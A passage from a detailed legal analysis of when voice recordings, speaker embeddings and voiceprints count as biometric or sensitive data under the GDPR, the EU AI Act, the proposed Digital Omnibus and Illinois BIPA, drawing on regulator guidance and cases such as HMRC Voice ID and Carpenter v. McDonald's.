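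Jasserand takes "allow" in the last part of the definition to refer to speaker identification and "confirm" to refer to speaker verification. The Commission's proposal mentioned only data that "allow" identification, so the addition of "confirm" makes it clearer that a one-to-one check is enough. The ICO stresses that this part of the definition concerns whether the information can identify someone, not whether its holder intends to use it that way. A speaker embedding computed for some other purpose therefore still meets this part if it can pick the speaker out.

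### How far recordings resemble photographs

The GDPR's recitals are introductory passages that help readers interpret its rules. Under Recital 51, photographs are biometric data "only when processed through a specific technical means" that allows unique identification or authentication. A face template computed from a holiday photograph is therefore biometric data, although the photograph itself is not. The recital does not mention sound, but the EDPB writes in a footnote that "the same reasoning applies to voice".

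A recording is like a photograph in the respect that matters most, because both preserve someone's features in a form that people can recognise and from which software can later compute a template. If preserving that information were enough to create biometric data, nearly every clear portrait would qualify, contrary to the recital. Merely digitising sound cannot count as "specific technical processing" either, because a digital camera does the equivalent with light.

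The short-time spectrum that speech software computes is harder to classify. Computing it is technical, but the spectrum describes the whole sound and does little to separate the speaker from the words or the background noise, whereas an embedding is designed to separate them.

Article 4(14) complicates this by giving "facial images" as an example of biometric data. Jasserand proposes that only images good enough for recognition qualify, which depends on factors such as lighting and camera resolution. For voices, the equivalents would be the length of the recording, the background noise and the quality of the line. Ten minutes of clear speech might then be biometric data from the start, while a muffled shout would not be. This test would be hard to apply because whether a recording is good enough depends on software that keeps improving. An organisation knows what processing it has carried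 out, but it can't know what future software could do with its recordings.

### Whether raw audio is already biometric data

The ICO applies the rule for photographs to voice recordings. In its example, an employer records a meeting and can recognise a member of staff who never gave their name. The recording is personal data but not biometric data, because nobody has applied specific technical processing to the person's voice. The employer then buys software that enrols everyone who attends and attributes each remark to a speaker. According to the ICO, every stage of that process involves biometric data.

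In an earlier version of the guidance, the ICO gave a second reason for excluding the meeting recording: it did not by itself allow or confirm anyone's unique identification. The ICO has since dropped this reason and now relies only on how the recording is processed. That is an improvement, because a clear recording contains the information needed to compute a voiceprint.

The EDPB seems to take the opposite view when it "recalls that voice data is inherently biometric personal data". Read most broadly, this sentence means that a recording is biometric data as soon as it exists. A practical argument for that reading is that anyone who holds the audio can later compute a voiceprint from it without the speaker's knowledge.

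*The GDPR & Speech Data* (Nautsch, Jasserand and colleagues, 2019) also supports a broad approach. The paper, which lawyers and engineers wrote for speech researchers, warns that intrusion is possible from the moment of capture and notes that features computed early in the process can help software recognise words, speakers or emotions. It concludes that speech data is "likely to qualify as sensitive data". But this argument relies partly on what speech can reveal about health, ethnic origin and other matters, so it does not establish that an unprocessed recording meets the definition in Article 4(14).

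Jasserand's own analysis lies between the two regulators' positions. She treats a living voice as raw data, outside the definition. In her view, technical processing produces either a sample, which is a captured representation of a trait before feature extraction, or a template. A recording made for a recognition system could therefore count as biometric data before anyone computed an embedding. The ICO comes close to this view in its meeting example, where capturing new samples is one of the stages that involve biometric data.

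The EDPB's sentence is hard to accept literally because it would make the words "specific technical processing" redundant for voices, and its own footnote quotes the definition that contains those words. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the board acknowledges that the nature of data is not always enough to place it in a special category, and it treats a voice as special category data when someone uses it to identify the speaker. The sentence is more convincing as a general description of voices than as a ruling that every recording is biometric data.

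The disagreement therefore matters less than it first appears to, since neither regulator would apply the strictest rules to an ordinary recording just because it contains someone's voice. Classifying a recording as biometric data can still matter for duties that apply to biometric data in general. Nautsch and colleagues note that most EU countries list the processing of biometric data among activities that require a formal risk assessment. If every recording were biometric data, an ordinary call archive might need one too. Courts could also decide the question differently, because regulators' guidance does not bind them. The ICO is reviewing its guidance after a change in UK law.

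### What "unique" has to mean

"Unique identification" cannot require a trait that no two people share, because the GDPR names fingerprint data as an example and, as Jasserand notes, nobody has proved that even fingerprints are unique. Identification does not have to be infallible either, since all biometric systems work with probabilities. In earlier guidance, the ICO called bodily traits "unique to every person". It now says only that they typically vary from person to person, which fits the evidence on voices.

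A name attached to a recording helps to make it personal data, but the ICO ignores such outside information when it assesses *unique* identification. It considers only whether the biometric information itself allows someone to be "singled out with accuracy", a test it draws from UK case law. The holder does not need to learn the person's name. Jasserand quotes similar language from a 2013 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, about information that allows people to be "identified with precision".

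Jasserand defines biometric data more narrowly than the ICO. She argues that it must relate to someone who is identified, not merely identifiable, so data from a comparison that finds no match would remain ordinary personal data. A bank would then not know which rules applied to a caller's voice until it had finished the comparison. The ICO avoids this problem by including data from failed attempts. Its approach also fits the word "allow" better, since data can allow an identification that nobody has yet made.

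Neither the EDPB nor the ICO gives an error rate at which recognition becomes accurate enough, but some cases are clear from research on voices. The speaker embeddings that Bäckström and colleagues tested nearly always singled out the speaker, while a stored pitch measurement hardly singles anyone out.

An embedding computed from half a second of speech is a borderline case. A company should not be able to avoid the rules by choosing a poor recogniser, so it makes more sense to ask whether data of that kind allow recognition in reasonable conditions than how often one system succeeds on a bad phone line.

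### The definition applied to five cases

Suppose a bank archives Anna's call to settle any dispute about what she said. The recording is personal data, but on the ICO's reading it is not biometric data. Even on the EDPB's broadest reading, the bank is not using it to identify her by voice. But if the bank runs the archive through speaker recognition software to look for known fraudsters, it creates biometric data about every caller it checks, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

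A voice login meets every part of the definition, because the bank computes and stores Anna's voiceprint to confirm who is calling. The ICO also counts comparisons that find no match, so the bank processes biometric data even when it rejects an impostor.

The EDPB points out that a voice assistant that uses speech to recognise its owner may also have to analyse the voices of visitors and relatives who never signed up. To reduce this, it suggests starting speaker verification only when the user opens a protected service, such as a banking app.

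Meeting transcription is harder to classify because products differ. Some software only converts speech to text, which does not identify anyone by voice. Software that compares speakers with colleagues' enrolled voices and adds their names to the transcript uses biometric data to identify them, as in the ICO's example.

Diarisation, which labels people "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", is harder to classify. The software may compute embeddings and delete them when the meeting ends. The ICO counts such information as biometric data however briefly it exists, provided it can single people out, so embeddings that can do this are probably biometric data. It is uncertain whether the software uses them to identify anyone *uniquely*. The ICO holds that a person can be uniquely identified without being named, which suggests that it does, but the labels apply only within that recording.

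The AEPD does not resolve this in its advice on transcription, but it tells organisations to check whether a service does anything besides transcribing, such as identifying speakers biometrically, inferring emotions or using the recordings to retrain its model. A provider that retrains the model for its own purposes becomes responsible for that processing and needs a separate legal basis for it.

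The AEPD adds in *AI Voice Transcription (II)*, published in April 2026, that a transcript is not neutral text, because it attributes words to a particular person. In its example, the software transcribes the surname "Schindler" as "Hitler". The organisation must correct such errors without undue delay. Attributing a remark to the wrong speaker can do similar harm, whether or not the software used biometric data to choose the name. The AEPD also wants people to see or hear a signal for as long as the recording lasts. It has rejected the idea that joining a meeting after a warning is enough to give valid consent.

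A developer might compute an embedding from Anna's speech only to help a speech recogniser adjust to her accent. The embedding may still be able to single her out, in which case it would be biometric data on the ICO's reading, even though nobody is using it to identify her. If the developer had trained the network to discard what distinguishes one speaker from another, the embedding might fall outside the definition, but only testing could show whether it did.

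Developers can also improve speech recognition without computing speaker embeddings. In the EDPB's example, a user has to repeat a command three times, reviewers correct the transcripts, and the company adds the recordings and transcripts to its training data. This training is still a separate use of personal data, and the company generally cannot justify it as necessary for its contract with the user, because the assistant works without it.

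A podcast archive often contains long, clear recordings of named speakers, which are ideal for making voiceprints. The episodes are personal data even if anyone can download them, but on the ICO's reading, storing and streaming them does not make them biometric data. A researcher who computed voice embeddings to find every episode featuring a particular guest would create biometric data and use it to identify people.

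Nautsch and colleagues warn that publicly available speech is not necessarily speech that the speaker chose to publish. This matters because one exception to the GDPR's strictest rules covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. A podcast host has usually chosen to publish her own voice, but someone heard in an old news clip may have had no say.

### Why the AI Act covers more voice data

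The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024, which applies alongside the GDPR, defines biometric data in Article 3(34) much as the GDPR does, but does not require that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The data must still be personal data and result from specific technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural traits.

The GDPR and the AI Act can classify the same voice measurements differently. Suppose a program measures the pitch, loudness and speed of a call-centre worker's speech and reports that he sounds angry. If these measurements are too crude to single him out, they are not biometric data under the GDPR. They can still be biometric data under the AI Act, which defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data.

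Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, therefore warns that transcription services with emotion detection may involve prohibited AI systems. The ban does not cover systems that analyse only customers' emotions, but the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use and requires that people exposed to it be informed.

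Under Recital 18, detecting that someone is shouting or whispering is not emotion recognition unless the system uses this to infer an emotion. Detecting pain or tiredness does not count either, because these are physical states. Software that only searches a transcript for angry words is probably also excluded, because it analyses what someone said rather than the characteristics of their voice.

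The AI Act also regulates biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to groups based on their biometric data. It bans systems that do this to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with exceptions for some dataset labelling and some law enforcement uses. It lists other categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk.

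A feature is not biometric categorisation if it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Accent detection might qualify for this exception if a speech recogniser needs it to produce an accurate transcript. A company that sells guesses about callers' ethnic origin could not use the exception, because the guesses are the service it sells.

Recital 14 of the AI Act says biometric data can allow categorisation and emotion recognition as well as identification, which suggests that the data need not be able to identify the speaker. A company might argue that the identification requirement still applies, because the same recital links the Act's concept of biometric data to the GDPR's. But an employer could then evade the ban on inferring emotions at work by using measurements of the same voices that are too crude to identify the speakers.

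## When voice data counts as sensitive data in European law

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive information, which it calls special category data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Special category data includes information that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data about health or sexual orientation. It also includes "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A voice dataset can therefore fall under the prohibition if someone uses it to recognise the speakers, or if it reveals something sensitive about them.

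### Purpose or capability

Lawyers can read the phrase about biometric data in two ways. On the purpose reading, biometric data is special category data only if someone processes it to recognise people. On the capability reading, it is special category data if it could be used to recognise people, whatever its holder intends.

The wording of Article 9 favours the purpose reading. Data counts as biometric under Article 4(14) only if it allows or confirms unique identification, so the words "for the purpose of" in Article 9 would add nothing if the article covered all biometric data. The EDPB follows this reading in its Guidelines 3/2019 on video cameras, where it tells organisations to consider the nature of the data, the means of processing and the purpose.

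The argument for the capability reading is based on risk. A thief can use a stolen voiceprint regardless of why it was created, and Anna cannot change her voice as she would a password. A company can also quickly change its purpose for using voiceprints without any speaker noticing. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that merely keeping people's fingerprints and DNA interferes with their private lives. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention protects "biometric data uniquely identifying a person", with no reference to purpose.

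The purpose reading is the stronger of the two interpretations of Article 9. The risks of stored voiceprints are real, but other parts of the GDPR address them, including its rules on security and on reusing data for new purposes. The purpose reading also still covers voiceprints that have not yet been used. A bank that stores voiceprints for logins starting next month is already processing them for the purpose of identifying people.

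Suppose a university holds 10,000 hours of interviews for a dialect study, and nobody uses them to recognise anyone. The table shows whether the collection would count as sensitive as biometric data. The last row shows what would happen if the university changed its plans.

| What the university holds | Purpose reading | Capability reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | No | Only if a recording already counts as biometric data |
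| Recordings, plus speaker embeddings used to group similar accents | No | Yes, if the embeddings can single people out |
| Voiceprints kept to find the same speakers in other archives | Yes | Yes |

The choice of reading matters most for the middle row. Many speech laboratories compute embeddings for purposes unrelated to recognising people, and on the capability reading they would all need an Article 9 exception. If a court adopted that reading and also held that all voice data is inherently biometric, every archive of identifiable speech in Europe would need one too.

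### Sensitive information in words and in sound

A recording can be sensitive because of what people say, even if nobody runs speaker recognition on it. A caller who tells her insurer about her chemotherapy has given it health data, and a transcript of the call would be just as sensitive. The sound of a voice can also reveal something about the speaker, as with slurring after a stroke or an accent that suggests where she grew up.

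How a dataset was assembled can reveal as much about the speakers as the recordings do. If a memory clinic publishes its patients' speech, anyone who recognises a voice learns that the speaker attended the clinic. Healthy volunteers in the same dataset are affected too, because the GDPR's definition of health data covers good health as well as bad.

### The EU court's ruling on inferred data

In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on data that reveals sensitive information indirectly, in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, case C-184/20. As Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) explains, a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required officials, and some people outside the civil service, to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published information from the declarations on its website, and this information could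 include the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could usually work out a person's sexual orientation from the two names, even though nobody had to declare it.

The Court held that publishing data likely to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing special category data. Article 9 of the GDPR refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or beliefs, but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected the argument that "concerning" requires a more direct link, because that reading would have treated some kinds of sensitive data differently from others and would not have fitted the GDPR as a whole.

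Two later judgments extended this approach. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data even though the customer may be buying it for someone else, so the inference about the customer's health does not have to be certain.

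The *Meta* judgment also means that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. If one recording in 1,000 mentions an illness, a religion or a union meeting, a corpus of 10,000 recordings would contain about ten such recordings, and the chance that it contained none would be about 1 in 20,000.

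### How reliably software can infer sensitive traits

The evidence that voice recordings reveal health is mixed. For a 2020 contest called ADReSS, Luz, Haider and colleagues assembled recordings of 156 people describing a picture. Half had Alzheimer's disease, and the two groups were matched for age and sex. On the 48 people in the test set, the organisers' basic system was right 62.5% of the time using sound alone and 75% using transcripts. The best entry reached 89.6%, using a language model on transcripts with pauses marked. At least with these methods, words and pauses revealed more than tone of voice.

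Such a system would be much less reliable among ordinary callers, few of whom have Alzheimer's. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 callers had the disease and the software were right 90% of the time, both for them and for healthy callers. It would correctly flag 45 people with Alzheimer's but also flag 95 healthy people, so only 32% of the flagged callers would have the disease.

High accuracy can also come from something other than illness in the voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could detect COVID-19 in recordings of 67,842 people in the UK coughing, exhaling and reading a sentence aloud. They measured how often an infected person would score higher than an uninfected one, which would be 50% by guessing. The figure fell from 84.6% to 61.9% when they compared people with similar symptoms and backgrounds, because much of the apparent success came from how the participants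 had been recruited.

Ethnic origin is even harder to infer from a voice, because accent is only loosely related to it. People learn an accent from those around them, so two sisters of Turkish descent raised in Hamburg and Leeds will speak differently. Speaker embeddings also reveal accent less reliably than gender, which is not special category data under Article 9.

### Whether an accent or a hoarse voice is enough

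A literal reading of the Court's rulings could make almost every recording sensitive, since nearly everyone has an accent and many recordings contain a cough. A cautious organisation could treat all speech as special category data, but that would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the GDPR. Recital 51 says that processing photographs should not systematically count as processing special category data. The reason it gives concerns biometrics, but the statement would mean little if every portrait were sensitive because it showed someone's skin colour.

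The EDPB's video guidelines take the same approach. According to the board, footage of someone who wears glasses or uses a wheelchair is not special category data in itself, but becomes so if someone processes it to deduce sensitive information. The wheelchair example is lenient towards camera operators, since a wheelchair usually reveals more about a person's health than a hoarse voice, which may come from laryngitis or just from shouting.

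The ICO's test suits voices well. Data is probably special category data if an organisation can infer something sensitive from it with reasonable certainty. An educated guess is not enough, unless the organisation uses it to treat people differently. UK regulators do not have to follow the EU court's recent rulings, and *Lindenapotheke* suggests that the Court would accept a weaker inference than the ICO would. But the Lithuanian declarations and the medicine orders both supported fairly strong inferences, and an accent usually doesn't.

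So a recording should not usually count as sensitive just because the speaker has an accent or a hoarse voice. It should count if someone labels the speakers by likely ethnic origin or gives each a depression score, even if the results are inaccurate, because under *Meta* a wrong inference still counts. It should also count if the context makes the clue much stronger, as when a hoarse voice appears in a dataset called "throat cancer, before treatment".

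Severe speech disorders are a borderline case. A doctor may recognise the speech of someone with advanced Parkinson's disease in seconds, so a clear recording of a named patient could reveal his health to many listeners even without a diagnosis attached. A company with a million ordinary calls probably holds some such recordings but has no practical way to find them without analysing every caller's health.

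### What the classification changes

An organisation that processes ordinary personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Companies often choose "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. To process special category data, they also need one of the exceptions listed in Article 9, which do not include legitimate interests.

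The exception most open to businesses is explicit consent. A caller has to agree through a clear statement after learning what will happen to her voice, and carrying on with the call is not enough. She must also have a real choice, so a bank that offers voice login needs another login method, such as a PIN, for people who decline. She can withdraw her consent later, and the bank would then normally have to delete her voiceprint.

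Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, before anyone processes special category data on a large scale. Voice data that falls outside Article 9 can also require one if the risks are high.

Article 9(2)(j) makes an exception for research, but it applies only if an EU or national law permits the research. Researchers also need safeguards, such as pseudonymisation where possible. German law lets researchers use special category data without consent if their interests substantially outweigh those of the participants. UK law requires the research to be in the public interest. A consortium that shares patients' speech across borders may therefore have to meet different conditions in each country.

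Article 9(4) also lets countries add conditions for biometric, genetic and health data, and some exceptions leave room for national laws. The Netherlands allows the use of biometric data to identify people when necessary for authentication or security. A Dutch company might therefore justify a voice login without explicit consent, while a company in a country without such a law could not. But the exception is narrow. In 2020 the Dutch regulator fined a company 725,000 euros for scanning employees' fingerprints to record attendance, because the company had neither valid consent nor a sufficient security need.

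### The Voice ID case

The leading European case on voiceprints concerns the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which in January 2017 began asking callers to some of its helplines to record their voices as passwords. According to the ICO's *Using biometric data in a fair, transparent and accountable manner* (2019), the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that HMRC had not told callers they could refuse, and there was no clear option for those who did not want to register.

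Biometric data became a special category in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. HMRC had already launched the service, so it then needed an Article 9 exception for the voiceprints it had collected. It changed its enrolment process in October 2018 and tried to get explicit consent from people who had enrolled earlier. The law firm DWF notes that some of them never responded.

The ICO issued a preliminary notice in April 2019 and a final one on 9 May. The law firm Birketts reports that HMRC held more than 7 million voice records and had not completed an impact assessment before introducing the system. The ICO also stressed the imbalance of power between HMRC and its callers, especially those who depended on it for benefits.

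HMRC had until 5 June 2019 to delete every voiceprint for which it lacked explicit consent, and it had to make its suppliers do the same. This affected about 5 million people, according to Tax Journal. According to National Technology News' *ICO warns over biometric data consent*, HMRC kept the service and the voiceprints of about 1.5 million people after its permanent secretary wrote that he was satisfied the service should continue.

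HMRC paid no fine. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Calls Out HMRC for Illegal Biometric Data Collection* reports that the ICO thought the breach was unlikely to cause damage or distress, and took account of HMRC's later attempts to get consent. The deletion order was still a serious penalty because it removed most of the database HMRC had built over two years.

The case establishes, at least for the UK regulator, that a one-to-one check of a claimed identity counts as "uniquely identifying" someone under Article 9, even though it involves no search. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, HMRC should have treated the characteristics of callers' voices as special category data. The dispute over purpose and capability remains open, because HMRC computed the voiceprints in order to recognise callers.

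### Later decisions

The best-known biometric cases since then have involved faces and fingerprints. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to monitor staff attendance. Jenner & Block's *The ICO Continues to Clamp Down on the Use of Biometric Recognition* reports that the company had processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. Serco said that sign-in sheets and ID cards were prone to error and abuse. The ICO found that Serco had no lawful basis for the processing and no valid condition for using special category data.

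An employer that wanted staff to clock in by voice would face the same objections that Serco faced. According to Slaughter and May, Serco told employees in its written procedure that they could be disciplined for refusing to use the system. The ICO doubted that employees would have felt able to object even if Serco had told them they could. Serco had also failed to say, when the processing began, which legal obligation or right it was relying on.

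A Hungarian case shows that voice analysis can break the law without any finding of special category data. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, then roughly 700,000 euros, for using software to assess customers' emotions in recorded calls. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The regulator based the fine on matters such as legal basis, transparency and the right to object, not on Article 9.

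### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft would have limited some of Article 9's protection to data that directly reveals sensitive information, which would have undone much of the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal but kept two new exceptions to Article 9, one for biometric verification and one for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems by accident.

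The verification exception, Article 9(2)(l), would let an organisation check a claimed identity without explicit consent if the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are under the person's sole control. Under the Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), sole control could mean that the voiceprint stays on the person's own device, or that the organisation stores it encrypted and only the person holds the key. The organisation must be technically unable to read the data or use it for anything except the comparison. It should also choose a less intrusive method if one works equally well.

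Most current voice logins would fail this test. When Anna rings her bank, the bank's computers compare her voice with a voiceprint that the bank can read. HMRC's Voice ID had the same basic structure. An app that compared her voice with a voiceprint on her phone, and sent the bank only a yes or no, could qualify. The Commission's version was less strict and allowed an organisation to gain knowledge of the biometric data for a very limited time during the check.

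A bank can avoid ever receiving a fingerprint, but it has to receive Anna's voice to talk to her by phone, and it can compute a new voiceprint from a recording of the call. Computing that voiceprint would fall outside the exception. Comparing her with a watchlist of known fraudsters would also fall outside it, because the exception covers only one-to-one checks.

Large datasets almost always contain some sensitive information, so the AI exception, Article 9(2)(k), would cover "incidental and residual" special category data in the development and operation of AI. In the May draft, developers must first try to avoid collecting such data and must erase any they identify. If erasure is impossible or would take a manifestly disproportionate effort, they must keep the data from influencing outputs or reaching anyone else. They must also check regularly that these measures work and document the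 results.

A company that trains a speech recogniser on podcasts could use this exception for the occasional guest who mentions an illness, if it had made a real effort to filter out such passages. A company that builds a depression detector could not use it, because it needs the health data. The exception also would not cover sensitive things that users say to a voice assistant, since the May draft excludes data collected through prompts.

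Accents fit the exception badly. If an accent revealed ethnic origin, that information would be present throughout the person's speech, and nobody could erase it without altering the voice. Developers also deliberately collect varied accents to make their systems work for more people, so the information is neither incidental nor residual. The exception therefore works for speech only if an ordinary accent is not special category data.

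In mid-2026, the EU approved a separate package of changes to its AI rules that includes a rule on testing for bias. Providers of high-risk AI systems may process special category data to detect and correct bias only where this is "strictly necessary", and others may do so under strict safeguards (Lewis Silkin, 2026). A developer who needed to record speakers' ethnic origin to find out whether a system misunderstands some groups more often would consult this rule.

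### The regulators' opinion and the state of negotiations

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026. In their press release, they welcomed the verification exception where the individual has sole control of the means of checking (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted the recital to make clear that organisations should use less intrusive methods where reasonable. The Council's May draft contains wording to that effect.

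The regulators thought the AI exception needed improvement, but they objected most strongly to the proposed change to the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to specify that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the people concerned. The regulators warned that companies might organise themselves to fall outside the GDPR, according to the legal news site Lexgo. The change could have affected speech datasets where someone else holds the speakers' names.

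The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition of personal data and added safeguards to the provisions on biometric verification and AI training, according to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Some governments think the safeguards go too far, and one of them gives the extra conditions for biometric verification as one reason it doubts that the package still simplifies anything (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026).

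The European Parliament must agree on a position before it can begin negotiations with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to the campaign group noyb. Rudl reported in October that the Parliament expected to agree on its position in February 2027. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that by early December the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. As of December 2026, neither of the proposed GDPR exceptions is law, so a bank that wants to check voices still needs explicit consent or another existing exception.

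### How to classify a voice dataset

An organisation can ask the following questions about each dataset it holds. They are based on the purpose reading and on the ICO's view that an ordinary recording is not yet biometric data.

1. Could anyone identify the speakers by means they are reasonably likely to use? If not, the GDPR does not apply. If so, or if nobody has checked, treat the dataset as personal data and continue.
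2. Has anyone computed embeddings or other data that can single speakers out, or do they plan to? If not, go to question 4.
3. Is the aim to recognise people, now or later? If so, this is special category data, even when the system only confirms a claimed identity. If the embeddings serve another purpose, write that purpose down, restrict access and delete them once they are no longer needed.
4. Do the words, the labels or the way the speakers were chosen reveal health, ethnic origin, beliefs or another protected trait? If so, those recordings are special category data. If they cannot be separated from the rest, treat the whole dataset that way.
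5. Does anyone analyse the sound to infer such a trait, or could a likely recipient infer it with reasonable certainty? If so, Article 9 applies, even if some of the inferences are wrong. An ordinary accent or a hoarse voice is not normally enough.
6. If the answer to question 3, 4 or 5 is yes, find an Article 9 exception as well as an Article 6 basis for each use. Check national law and carry out an impact assessment if the processing is on a large scale. If all the answers are no, an Article 6 basis is enough, but an impact assessment may still be necessary.
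7. Has anything changed? Go through the questions again before using the data for a new purpose, adding labels or giving anyone else a copy.

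## What counts as a voiceprint under Illinois law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 protects voiceprints but does not define the word. A company that holds someone's voiceprint without consent may owe that person $1,000 or more, but it owes nothing under the Act if it holds only a recording. The judge in the leading case on voices has declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

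### What the Act requires

The Act protects "biometric identifiers", which are limited to fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", meaning information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual". A code that a shop computes from a customer's voiceprint to look up her account would probably be biometric information. Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes both definitions in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

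The Act also lists things that are not biometric identifiers, including photographs, signatures, writing samples and descriptions of tattoos. Voice recordings appear on neither list. The legislature hardly needed to exclude them, because the Act covers voiceprints rather than voices, but a plaintiff could argue that it would have excluded recordings along with photographs if it had wanted to.

Before a company obtains a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data. *Order re: Discovery Dispute* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that the data must be destroyed when the original purpose has been met or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The law also forbids selling or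 otherwise profiting from the data, restricts its disclosure and requires reasonable security.

These duties fall on private organisations, with some large exemptions, including one for financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules. If Anna's bank were in Illinois, it could enrol her voice without following BIPA, while a shop would need her written release.

### Damages and the 2024 amendment

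Someone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Courts can also order the company to change its practices and pay the plaintiff's legal fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs do not have to show harm beyond the violation itself. This makes the Act well suited to class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position.

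In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a case about employees' fingerprints, the same court held that a company commits a new violation each time it collects someone's biometric data without consent. White Castle had estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in August 2024 by amending the law so that each person can recover at most once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. The amendment also made clear that an electronic signature counts as a written release.

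The amendment can greatly reduce how much a person can claim from a voice service they use several times a day. If each voice message produced a voiceprint, someone who sent 200 messages could have claimed $200,000 for negligence under the earlier rule, but can claim only $1,000 now. A class of a million people could still claim $1 billion. Federal trial judges at first disagreed about whether the limit also applied to conduct before the amendment.

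### Three tests for a voiceprint

Lawyers and judges have relied on three ideas of when a voiceprint exists, which lead to different results in common situations. Under a measurement test, a voiceprint exists as soon as software extracts measurements from a voice. Under a capability test, it exists when whoever holds the data could use it to identify the speaker. Under a use test, it exists only when the holder uses it to identify the speaker.

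| What a company does | Measurement test | Capability test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives customers' calls without analysing them | No voiceprint | Disputed | No voiceprint |
| Converts speech to text and deletes its measurements | Voiceprint | Depends on what the measurements could reveal | No voiceprint |
| Computes speaker embeddings to separate the voices in a meeting | Voiceprint | Voiceprint, if they can single people out | No voiceprint |
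| Checks customers' identities by voice | Voiceprint | Voiceprint | Voiceprint |

The measurement test is easy to apply, but it covers far too much. Speech recognisers measure sound to work out what somebody said, and even a music app that displays the loudness of a recording measures any voice in it. Under this test, the word "identifier" also has no effect.

The use test gives effect to that word, but it fits badly with the duty to get consent *before* collecting a voiceprint. Under the test, a company could store millions of voiceprints for years without consent and break the law only when it first searched them, when it would be too late to give notice before collection. The definitions also count against the test, since the words "used to identify" appear in the definition of biometric information but not in the list of biometric identifiers.

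The capability test avoids both problems, but it doesn't settle whether the data must be enough to identify the speaker on its own, or whether it counts if the company could identify the speaker by combining it with all its other data and software.

### The drive-through at McDonald's

In 2021 Shannon Carpenter sued McDonald's over a voice assistant that took his orders at a drive-through in Lombard, Illinois. He alleged that it measured customers' voices and combined the results with other information to recognise returning customers. In 2022 a federal judge in Illinois allowed his main claim to proceed. According to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, the judge thought that pitch, volume or accent alone could not uniquely identify anyone, but that Carpenter had plausibly alleged more than that. The judge also wrote that a company may violate BIPA by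 collecting a voiceprint that "merely could be used to identify" someone, which is the capability test.

McDonald's then asked for summary judgment, a decision without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. McDonald's (2023) argued in its memorandum that the assistant recognised speech, not speakers. It said the assistant turned sound into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and matched them to menu items. When a customer asked for a hamburger, the assistant added one to the order but did nothing to identify the customer. Carpenter's own expert agreed that the assistant did not perform speaker recognition.

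McDonald's relied partly on *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines a voiceprint as a "distinctive pattern of curved lines and whorls" that a machine makes "for the purpose of identifying an individual speaker". The Illinois Attorney General adopted much the same definition in a 2017 opinion. The lines and whorls date from the time of Kersta's spectrograms, and hardly any modern system would make voiceprints if courts required them. The reference to purpose is more useful because it would exclude an ordering system while covering voiceprints that a company has made but not yet used, much as Article 9 of the GDPR does.

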